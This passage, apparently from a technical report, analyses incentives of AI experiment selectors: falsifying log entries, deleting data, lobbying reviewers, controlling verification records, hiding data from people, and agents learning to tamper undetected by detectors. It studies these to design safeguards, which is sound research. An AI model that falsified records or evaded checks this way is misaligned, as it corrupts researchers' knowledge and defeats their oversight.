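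The registry that the next experiment will start from lies outside the step. Auto-Psych's selector has no incentive to influence it, but a campaign-level version would. In the coin-flip domain, the system gives all surviving theories equal probability before each experiment, so eight theories leave 3 bits to learn and two leave only 1. Because the probabilities reset each time, the information gains from successive experiments don't add up to total progress on a fixed target, and a selector that maximised their sum could score higher by keeping weak theories in the registry. The researchers had the opposite problem in one run, where their rule for discarding theories would have removed all but one after the first experiment. That would have left nothing for the next experiment to distinguish, so they relaxed the rule.

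### The two selectors compared

The table covers the first decision in a campaign. "Present" means the diagram admits the incentive, and "absent" means it rules the incentive out. The entries assume that the score depends on real results and that the one-step selector has not been shaped by a longer training process based on its success over whole campaigns.

| Variable | Type of incentive | One-step selector | Campaign-level selector |
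|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question that the experiment cannot change | Control | Absent | Absent |
| Result and record of the current experiment | Control | Present | Present |
| Participants' condition during the current experiment | Control | Present | Present |
| Later state of the target, if the experiment can change it and the score refers to it | Control | Present | Present |
| Approval of the current experiment, if the request can influence it | Control | Present | Present |
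| Money available now, if the selector can see it | Response | Present | Present |
| Accuracy of the instrument in later experiments | Control | Absent | Present |
| Approval of later tests | Control | Absent | Present |
| Money left for later experiments | Control | Absent | Present |
| Whether the campaign continues | Control | Absent | Present |
| Theories left for the next experiment to compare | Control | Absent | Present |
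| Reviewer's openness to persuasion, if it affects only later tests | Response | Absent | Present |

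## Manipulated records that count as information

Both kinds of selector have an incentive on the record of the current experiment. In the reviewer example, this incentive has been harmless so far because no arrow runs directly from the choice to the log. Adding such an arrow makes observation manipulation possible, meaning that the selector can change the record, or how it is produced, to raise its score without a matching gain in knowledge. The Scientist AI paper also warns about tampering with the sources of information gain.

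### A coin flip in the log

Suppose the selector has a fourth action, FAKE. In slot 1, it flips a coin instead of running a test, logs the outcome and labels it as a result of the precise test. The scoring model, which turns log entries into probabilities and then into a score, applies the precise test's 5% error rate to any entry with that label.

An entry of "yes" moves the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.95, and an entry of "no" moves it from 0.5 to 0.05. Either way, 0.286 bits of entropy remain, so the scoring model calculates a gain of 0.714 bits. The true mutual information between the entry and the answer is zero, because the coin is independent of the answer.

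A score based on the truth gives a third figure. The coin is right half the time, for a score of log₂(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.926 bits, and wrong the other half, for a score of log₂(0.05 / 0.5) = −3.322 bits. The average, −1.198 bits, is negative because the laboratory is now 95% sure of an answer that is wrong half the time, which is worse than staying 50% sure.

The manipulation can't be detected from the entry alone. A genuine, precise test would also come out "yes" half the time, so a check on how often each answer appears would find nothing unusual. Only a second measurement of the same target could show that the answer came from a coin flip.

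At even odds, the gain from manipulation comes entirely from the label. A coin flip labeled "rough test" would score 0.119 bits, the same as a real rough test. At uneven odds, the recorded result matters too. Suppose an honest rough test has said "yes", raising the probability to 0.7. A second "yes" from the rough test adds 0.259 bits to the score, while a "no" lowers it by 0.119. An honest repeat adds 0.100 bits on average, so a selector that can write its own entries scores higher by always recording the first result again, even if every label is correct.

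### Falsification under each horizon

A one-step selector fakes the result because FAKE scores 0.714 bits and TEST scores 0.119. For a campaign-level selector, the outcome depends on the second record. An honest entry in slot 2 agrees with the coin half the time, and a disagreement removes some or all of the certainty that the scoring model counted in slot 1. But if the selector alters the logging software so that the second entry copies the result of the coin flip, the two entries never disagree.

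| Choice in slot 1 | Slot 1, scored by the record | Both slots, scored by the record | Both slots, scored by the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.119 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| CALIBRATE | 0 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| LOBBY | 0 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| FAKE, then an honest entry | 0.714 | 0.599 | −0.473 |
| FAKE, then a repeat of the coin flip | 0.714 | 0.897 | −2.361 |

These are averages over what would really happen, not over what the scoring model predicts. If the selector can falsify only the first entry, it still prefers to lobby, but only while the chance that slot 2 takes place is above about 93%. Below that, falsifying the entry becomes the best choice. If the selector can falsify both entries, it does so. Honest data later in a campaign therefore deter a single false entry but give the selector a reason to falsify consistently.

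A selector can also choose FAKE by mistake. If its planning model assigned FAKE an error rate of 5%, it would wrongly expect 0.794 bits from the two slots. Correcting the planning model fixes this mistake. It does not help if the selector has learned from past scores what score FAKE receives, because in that case the scoring model needs correcting.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse the general form of the problem, in which an agent tampers with the input to its reward function. In their example, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area and can see only four tiles. By visiting a certain square it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a small picture to its camera lens. It collects the most reward by covering all four tiles with pictures and then walking to the goal area. The path is

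action → relation between world and observation → observation → reward.

They point out a partial safeguard against tampering. If the agent chooses its actions using the same observations that determine its reward, tampering also deprives it of information it may need later. With separate observations, tampering no longer has this drawback, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. This is an argument against letting an experiment selector keep a private clean copy of the data while the scoring model uses an editable log. The safeguard does little to deter a one-step selector, because its objective doesn't include any later choices that the lost information could make worse.

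### Three scores, three diagrams

Leaving out the ordinary route through the outcome, the diagrams for the three versions of the gain node are:

- Record: design → record → belief → gain
- Truth: design → record → belief → gain ← target
- Prediction: design → predicted gain ← previous belief

The record diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the record under either horizon. The one-step selector, whose best choice is FAKE, has this incentive under the formal definition. If it chose FAKE but the record were what it would have been after LOBBY, the log would be empty and the score would fall from 0.714 bits to zero.

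The truth diagram admits the same incentive because the record still lies on a directed path to the gain node. But a one-step selector now prefers TEST, at 0.119 bits, and its incentive is to make the record accurate. The graph test cannot distinguish this incentive from an incentive to falsify the record.

In the prediction diagram, the current record has no path to the gain node, so a one-step selector has no incentive to change it. A campaign-level selector may have one, through the second prediction:

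design 1 → record 1 → belief 1 → predicted gain 2.

A selector scored on predicted information gain can raise its score by deleting its own data. Suppose it runs TEST, earns the predicted 0.119 bits and then deletes the result. The belief returns to even odds, so there is again a full bit of uncertainty for the second experiment to resolve. That experiment's predicted gain rises from 0.307 to 0.357 bits, and the total rises from 0.426 to 0.475. Lobbying still scores higher in this example. A score based on the change in entropy after each experiment does not create this incentive, because a deleted result earns nothing.

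### The delusion box

An older argument suggests that a system whose only goal is knowledge would not fool itself. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box", a device between an agent and the world that can replace whatever the agent observes. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it. The paper's agents resemble AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of its observations and plans ahead.

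They considered four agents that differ in their objectives:

- A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If P is its probability that the box exists and r is the average reward it would get without the box, it uses the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). For r = 0.5, that is about 67%.
- A goal-seeking agent wants to see certain observations as soon as possible, and the box can supply them faster than the world can.
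- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce a regular sequence, because the real world might surprise it.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many explanations of the world as it can by some distant date. The output of a program that it wrote itself rules out very little, so it goes on observing the world.

Ring and Orseau present these as arguments rather than full proofs. They claim only that the knowledge-seeking agent will not *consistently* use the box, which allows for occasional use, and they make this claim about a version that already knows the true environment. They expect that a version that has to learn the environment will behave similarly.

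In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) restates the argument with two conditions. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers the world to the box if the agent cannot fully predict the world and the box cannot generate random observations. A box with access to a coin violates the second condition. Hibbard also notes that knowledge-seeking agents can behave in other unintended ways, so an agent that leaves the box alone may still be unsafe.

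### Noise and knowledge

Whether the coin tempts a knowledge-seeking agent depends on what "knowledge" means in its objective. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish two versions. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the uncertainty of its future observations, on the idea that surprising observations teach the most. An information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain about which environment it is in. In simplified notation, the two objectives are

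entropy-seeking: H(observations)

information-seeking: H(observations) − average H(observations | environment).

In a deterministic world the last term is zero and the two agents have the same incentives, because all uncertainty about the next observation comes from uncertainty about the environment. Ring and Orseau's agents explain their observations with deterministic programs, so their argument did not need to distinguish the two kinds of agent. In a world with randomness, the incentives can differ. An entropy-seeking agent values a box that produces eight random bits at 8 bits and the rough test at 1 bit. An information-seeking agent that knows where the random bits come from values them at zero and the rough test at 0.119 bits.

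*AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration, compares entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in a simulated grid. One tile next to the starting position emits uniformly random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally. Because the designers built the grid to trap entropy-seeking agents, the result shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is.

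Leike and Hutter also describe a way to mismeasure knowledge that involves no tampering. One action can distinguish two equally likely environments, but it has a 90% chance of ending the interaction before the agent observes anything. Another action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction and otherwise always produces the same observation. Only the first can teach the agent anything. But if an entropy formula leaves out the case where the interaction ends, its probabilities do not add up to 1, and it gives the first action 0.432 bits and the second 0.5. A selector whose experiments sometimes return no data could make the same error. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the error.

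*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain the same way experiment selectors do, but selectors are still vulnerable to the box, as the false record shows. The information-seeking agent values a random box at zero because its model includes the instruction it gave the box. The scoring model in the reviewer example does not represent FAKE, so it assigns 0.714 bits to the same coin flip.

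Whether the delusion-box argument holds depends on the scoring rule. If the score depends on the record, the argument holds only when the scoring model correctly describes every way the selector can alter the log. If the score depends on the truth, an undetected coin flip lowers the score by 1.198 bits and a detected one adds nothing, so the argument's conclusion holds even when the scoring model doesn't account for the tampering. If the score is a prediction, falsifying the current record cannot raise it, whether or not the selector values knowledge, because the score is already fixed when the record arrives.

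### Scores that take the selector's actions into account

If ignorance of FAKE is the problem, one remedy is to base the score on a belief that accounts for the selector's own actions. Hibbard (2012) proposed this for agents in general in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations. Its utility then depends on the state of the world in that model, not on the observations themselves.

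Hibbard's 2015 book gives an example with three hidden yes/no variables. The agent can see two of them, or overwrite what it sees, and it scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. The third variable always equals the previous value of one the agent can see. Because the sequence occasionally changes at random, the agent has to keep watching to guess well, and overwriting what it sees would only lower its score. Hibbard acknowledges that examples like this do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

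Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give three conditions for such a belief-based score. The observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can aim for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent must also have no incentive to change the model that produces its beliefs, which they show is possible if the agent ignores future changes to the model when it plans.

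They also consider a reward function that takes the complete history of actions and observations as input. In principle, it can reward the agent only for following a policy that is known to work, but programming that policy directly would usually be easier. For a selector, the practical version is a log of its actions that it cannot edit. If that log contains FAKE, the scoring model can set the entry's error rate to 50%, which reduces the gain to zero. The selector would still benefit from any method of falsification that leaves no trace in the log.

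### Hiding data from people

In all these cases the system's objective differs from what its designers want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a system with exactly the right objective would ever withhold data. It studies games in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, and neither sees everything. An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative view.

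Often the assistant's best policy is to reveal more. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant installs a program that works half the time, on a computer with logging switched off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the program works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when it will succeed, and the average rises from zero to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

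They find three situations in which even a well-meaning assistant has reason to hide something.

The assistant may know something that it cannot tell the person. Suppose a person asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. The assistant does best by removing the incompatible versions from the list. It would not need to do this if it could easily and reliably tell the person which versions are compatible.

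An assistant can also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn the person's preferences. In another example, a person strongly prefers one of two types of computer, and the assistant will later have to choose between those types for the person. The machines on offer now are both of one type. By making one appear to be of the other type, the assistant can learn the preference from the person's choice. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the person plays optimally or if the two can communicate freely in both directions.

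The last situation arises from human error. A person must choose between two command options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better. Emmons and colleagues model the person as more likely to err when the options look close in value. With their parameters, we calculate that the person's choice is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant shows the summary. No private information is involved, and letting the person and the assistant talk does not help.

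A selector that reports to a laboratory could be in any of these positions. If it has detected a faulty sensor but can only choose which readings to display, it has an incentive to hide that sensor's readings. This might help the researchers make better decisions, but an outsider who saw only that readings were missing could not tell whether the selector was hiding faulty data or hiding bad results to protect its score.

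Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, and that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference if we judge the assistant's policy as a whole. If the researchers know that the selector removes exactly the faulty readings, they can tell from the gaps which sensor is broken. It would be even simpler to let the selector attach a reason to each reading it rates as unreliable. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes time and that people and assistants sometimes fail to understand each other, so they expect interference to matter in practice.

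### Scoring by a separately trained prediction

When a system's objective is not exactly right, one remedy is to keep the selector from manipulating its score. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. In their redesign, a separate model, trained in advance on the user's preferences, predicts how many clicks each post would get, and the system earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones. This removes the path from the user's opinions to the reward. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, which is useful because it leads the system to keep recommending posts the user wants.

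The model must predict what the *original* user would click, excluding any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would receive if the user saw only that post. A path-specific objective serves the same purpose by ignoring effects that pass through chosen variables.

For an experiment selector, the separate model would predict how informative each design is, using data from instruments and people that the selector has not influenced. FAKE would then score zero if the model describes it correctly, whatever ends up in the log. This protection lasts only while the model stays separate. If the laboratory retrains it on the selector's own records, a new path opens:

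design → record → training data → predictive model → later predicted gain.

A separate model can also be wrong without any tampering, and a selector that searches through many designs tends to find those the model overrates. The redesign removes the incentive to change the record but does not make the predictions accurate.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that can corrupt its feedback, and they change which action the feedback applies to. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy according to the supervisor's approval of the action the agent asked about.

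Suppose the supervisor gives TEST an approval of 1 and FAKE an approval of 0, but carrying out FAKE adds 10 to the logged approval. With ordinary feedback, FAKE scores 10 and TEST scores 1. With decoupled feedback, the policy draws the action to carry out and the action to be rated independently. If it picks each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action, so TEST averages 1 + 5 = 6 and FAKE averages 0 + 5 = 5. TEST leads by 1 point, as it would without tampering.

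The proof for one of their algorithms follows the same reasoning. The expected update to the policy contains the true approval plus a corruption term. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the corruption term is the average corruption multiplied by the average change in the log-probability of the action asked about. That second average is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

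The result depends on the corruption adding the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise approval only for questions about themselves. If FAKE adds 10 only to questions about FAKE, it averages 5 in the example, while TEST averages 1. TEST would still have the higher average if the policy chose FAKE less than a tenth of the time. This fits their suspicion that the guarantee may hold while such actions are rare.

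They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in that world represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed differed from the true feedback by more than a set threshold.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
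| Ordinary rewards over many steps | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline, because an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still bumped into them occasionally. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to that level.

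The approval rows help compare one-step selectors with campaign-level ones. The agents in those rows looked only one step ahead and tampered much less than the agent with ordinary rewards. Uesato and colleagues observed that they tampered whenever they came across the blocks on their way to the apples but did not seek the blocks out. Because of their short horizon, they had no reason to create opportunities for tampering, though they still had a reason to take them.

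A more obvious remedy, training the agent against a tampering detector, can teach it to evade the detector. The detector flagged every episode in which a separate agent, trained without a detector, tampered. The agent trained against it eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

In these experiments, a neural network that had already learned the task from incorruptible rewards gave the approval, so the results do not show how well human supervisors would do. Supervisors would also have to judge actions whose outcomes they never see, which for a selector means judging the value of experiments that the laboratory may never run. Decoupling therefore cannot use the information gained from completed experiments and needs a supervisor or model that can recognise a good experiment in advance.

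### Scoring against verified truth

If a laboratory can find out the right answer later, it can score the selector's probabilities against that answer. In the reviewer example, faking once then has an average score of −0.473 bits over both slots, which is lower than the score of every honest option.

Verifying only some of the results may be enough. Suppose the laboratory checks a random share of single experiments against the truth and scores the rest by the record. TEST averages 0.119 bits under both rules, while FAKE averages −1.198 when checked and 0.714 when not. A one-step selector then chooses TEST if the laboratory checks more than about 31% of experiments. The selector must not be able to predict which experiments will be checked, or it will fake only the unchecked ones.

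The verification is itself a measurement with a record, which adds the path

design → verification record → gain

if the selector can influence it. A selector that controls both records can make the check agree with the coin flip every time. It then scores 0.926 bits, more than the 0.714 bits for an honest precise test, because the real test is sometimes wrong and the false check never contradicts the log. If the laboratory verifies every result, at least 38% of the checks would have to stay out of the selector's reach before TEST became the better choice. Verification by a different team, with different instruments, is therefore worth more than a larger number of checks through the same log.

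When nobody can look up the answers, the laboratory can verify only a sample of easier questions. If the selector can tell these questions from the others, its good behaviour on the sample is weak evidence of how it behaves on the rest. Scoring against the truth also doesn't reduce the incentive to lobby, since LOBBY leads to real knowledge and still averages 0.654 bits.

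## Checking how the selector was trained

A one-step objective alone does not determine a selector's incentives. Most selectors have been through an outer loop, which is any process that selects them by their results over many experiments, such as training, tuning or model choice. If the outer loop keeps the selectors whose campaigns went well, it can restore the incentives that the one-step objective removed.

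### Later gains return through the outer loop

Suppose the laboratory's one-step selector uses a neural network to estimate how much information each action will yield in slot 1, and picks the action with the highest estimate. With accurate estimates, it runs the test, which is worth 0.119 bits. The laboratory trains several versions of the network, and one wrongly estimates 0.2 bits for LOBBY, so it lobbies. This is a mistake under the one-step objective, because lobbying produces no data in slot 1. But this version's campaigns average 0.654 bits, compared with 0.426 for the accurate version, so the laboratory will keep the faulty version if it chooses by campaign average.

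This can happen with little data. If the laboratory runs a single campaign with each version, the lobbying version has about a 68% chance of gaining more information.

To represent the outer loop in a causal influence diagram, we make the policy the decision. The utility node is the score that the outer loop uses, and everything in between is a structure node, including the choice in slot 1 and the gains:

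policy → choice in slot 1 → reviewer's view → approval → test run in slot 2 → outcome 2 → record 2 → belief 2 → gain 2 → selection score.

This diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on approval, even though the selector's objective includes nothing after gain 1. The decision-maker here is the outer loop, which may be just a script that ranks results. It can favour policies that influence the reviewer even if it has no model of the reviewer.

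The path closes if the score includes only the gain in slot 1 of a fresh campaign. Scoring experiments one at a time is not enough. If the outer loop scores only the gain in slot 2, LOBBY averages 0.654 bits, CALIBRATE 0.604 and TEST 0.307, so preparation looks even better than it does over the whole campaign.

How much an outer loop can change a selector depends on what the loop can adjust. If the selector calculates expected information gain exactly from a model written by hand, the loop can adjust little besides the model's assumptions and the tie-breaking rule. It can adjust much more in a large neural network. Deep Adaptive Design deliberately trains such a network on total gain, but a laboratory that only meant to pick the best of several one-step selectors may do the same by accident.

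### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the effect in simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt that behaviour more often than by chance, and pursued if the learner does adopt it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For a selector that looks one step ahead, the incentive to lobby is normally hidden, but an outer loop can reveal it.

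They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a learner keeps such an incentive hidden. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best current prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step and becomes easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every time lowers this to about 1.25.

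The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passed if it mostly defected. Cooperating in this game resembles lobbying in the reviewer example, because both give up something now for a benefit one step later.

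With ordinary gradient-based training, learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, the outer loop compares the learners' results on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards did not change and each learner still learned only from the current step, but learners in large populations often failed. A large population is more likely to contain an outlier that does well by sacrificing current reward, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

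Some learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperating agents tend to have high rewards. They tested the two mechanisms separately. An outer loop that maximised the total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning agents with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

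The Q-learning result is easy to reconstruct. The agent cannot see its previous action and estimates one average reward for each action. If a share ρ of the data for each action comes from steps where the agent had just taken the same action, the averages are

defect: 0.5 − ρ

cooperate: ρ − 1.

Cooperation therefore looks better once ρ exceeds 0.75. An experiment selector that learns from logged scores could make the same error. If it flattered the reviewer in every request for long periods, good access and flattery would occur together in its data, and flattery would seem to help the current experiment. Letting the selector see its current permissions would help, because it could then compare requests made under the same permissions, just as comparing actions within each row of the table shows that defecting is better.

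### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which is its competitor in the outer loop.

We can try this with two laboratories, each with its own reviewer and data. In slot 1, one selector runs the test and the other lobbies. With swapping, the selectors change places before slot 2.

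| Selector | Gain in slot 1 | Gain in slot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST, no swap | 0.119 | 0.307 | 0.426 |
| LOBBY, no swap | 0 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| TEST, with swap | 0.119 | 0.654 | 0.773 |
| LOBBY, with swap | 0 | 0.307 | 0.307 |

Swapping reverses the ranking, so the outer loop now keeps the selector that runs the test. But swapping also penalizes useful preparation, because a selector that calibrates would leave the better instrument to its competitor. The selector that calibrates would total 0.307 bits, and its competitor would total 0.723 bits.

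In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method did not work in a third experiment, which simulated a news service. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and how often users visited depended on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, using 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, in 20 matched trials. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed interests more overall. At equal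 accuracy, it caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60% and smaller ones when it was below. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

Swapping failed possibly because, in this simulation, recommending what users already liked was immediately accurate and also strengthened their preference. An outer loop that rewarded only immediate accuracy would then still favour recommenders that cause this shift, whichever users they served next.

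Context swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which is false for laboratories that share a reviewer or a budget. Few laboratories have identical copies, so the method is best suited to selectors trained in simulation. The experiments are small simulations in which the researchers deliberately placed an incentive. They show that an outer loop can reveal such an incentive, but not how often this happens with real selectors.

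### The experiment generator in Scientist AI

The Scientist AI proposal, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives us a real design to check. Its 2025 version includes an experiment selector. The AI assigns probabilities to competing theories and proposes experiments to distinguish them, which people then carry out or simulate. Because there are too many possible experiments to list, a neural network called the experiment generator learns to propose good ones:

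1. The current generator proposes a candidate experiment, with some extra randomness to help it explore.
2. The AI draws a relevant theory at random, favouring those it considers more probable.
3. It simulates an outcome of the experiment, assuming that the theory is true.
4. It calculates how much more probable this outcome is under the theory than on average across all theories. The logarithm of that ratio becomes a training example for a second network, which learns to estimate an experiment's information gain from its description.
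5. The generator learns to propose experiments with higher estimated gains more often.

The logarithms in step 4, averaged over simulated outcomes, give the experiment's expected information gain, which is 0.119 bits for the rough test. After the second network learns these averages, the generator can train without simulating many outcomes for every experiment.

In the terms used here, the generator is a one-step selector with a score based on prediction:

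experiment → simulated outcomes → estimated gain.

Real records and later approvals are not on this path, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on them, but incentives inside the step remain. The generator samples experiments instead of always choosing the best, which helps only a little. If it sampled the harsh and mild stimuli from the perception experiment in proportion to their gains of 0.531 and 0.119 bits, it would pick the harsh one 82% of the time. The proposal therefore also uses the AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm and blocks dangerous or unethical experiments.

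The 2025 proposal warns that an AI designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of information gain. It proposes excluding tampering from the experiment's scope and modeling the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world. Whether this would stop the selector from choosing FAKE depends on how the designers exclude tampering. Removing FAKE from the options would work. Leaving false labels out of the model would not, because the model would then score the coin flip as a precise test result. If FAKE remains an option, the model has to represent it well enough to discount it.

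The proposal also considers an outer loop in which developers might use reinforcement learning to tune the system's settings, while each version still trains on static data inside a computer. This is a good answer for the part that makes predictions. For the experiment generator, it holds only if developers use simulated outcomes to decide which version to keep. If they chose the generator whose real experiments had been most informative, real records, reviewers and budgets would again be on a causal path to the selection score.

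### Training without a signal from consequences

LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, described a system with "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world" (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*). If two theories fit past observations equally well, the system averages over them instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them.

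The core of this design is the Predictor, a network that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train it to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset. Under a requirement called consequence-invariance, nothing in the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This requirement also covers how developers choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a network. They may use only measures calculated from the fixed dataset, which rules out an outer loop that keeps whichever version did best after deployment.

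LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The prediction is accurate because the footballer could influence the result. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions of events after deployment could favour the same behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues define the property formally by asking what happens when possible futures change places. A consequence shuffle, σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. Let Q(y | x) be the Predictor's probability for y given x, and let σQ be the Predictor that answers Q(σy | σx) to the same question. If J is the training objective, the three versions of consequence-invariance are:

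- Predictor: σQ = Q
- Objective: J(σQ) = J(Q)
- Training process: an update from σQ to σQ′ is as probable as an update from Q to Q′.

Each condition must hold for every consequence shuffle. The design requires only the second and third, because an untrained network makes uneven errors and almost certainly fails the first condition.

The exact Bayesian answer does satisfy the first condition. The dataset D belongs to the past, so shuffling does not affect it. Therefore

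P(σy | σx, D) = P(σx, σy, D) / P(σx, D) = P(x, y, D) / P(x, D) = P(y | x, D).

The middle step holds because a shuffle preserves prior probabilities.

An objective that rewards particular outcomes violates the second condition. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but using the first makes event A more likely and using the second makes event B more likely, where A and B have the same prior probability. If the objective rewards A and therefore ranks the first Predictor higher, a shuffle that swaps A and B should reverse the ranking. An invariant objective would give the same scores after the shuffle, so this objective is not invariant. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an informal argument and leave the exact relationship between the formal definition and the ban on signals from consequences to future work.

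In one of their examples, a marker moves one place left or right at each step. The chance of moving right equals the published forecast, kept between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker without making any errors. Swapping left and right is a consequence shuffle here, which means that an invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

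At position 0 it must forecast 50%, so it cannot push the marker towards position 3 from every starting point. It could still push the marker towards position 0, because the swap does not change that destination.

The amount of protection this gives depends on the available symmetries. In the reviewer example without lobbying, approval has a probability of 0.4 and refusal 0.6. Swapping them would change their probabilities, so the swap is not a consequence shuffle and gives no protection against favouring approval. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed how many useful shuffles exist, and that the formal property is hard to verify from a system's answers. A laboratory can more easily check the informal requirement, by reading the training code to see what determines each score.

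### From the training rule to a safety bound

The paper uses consequence-invariance to support a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" has a specific meaning here. Designers name a harmful event, and a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit. At every point in training, the bound is

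chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share among Predictors with similar loss. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument that R is small is that a Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger on many separate occasions in a way that served the same plan, and few patterns of error do that. Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small by giving training no direct signal toward those patterns. An outer loop based on results after deployment would supply such a signal. The bound follows from simple algebra, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in experiments could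 refute the claim that R is small, but Bengio and colleagues caution that experiments alone could not establish it.

### When new results enter the next dataset

A system that contributes to science eventually needs to learn from new experiments. Bengio and colleagues keep the results out of the current training run but allow them into a larger dataset for a later run. Within the current run, a Predictor gains nothing by influencing future data. Over several runs, however, there is a longer path:

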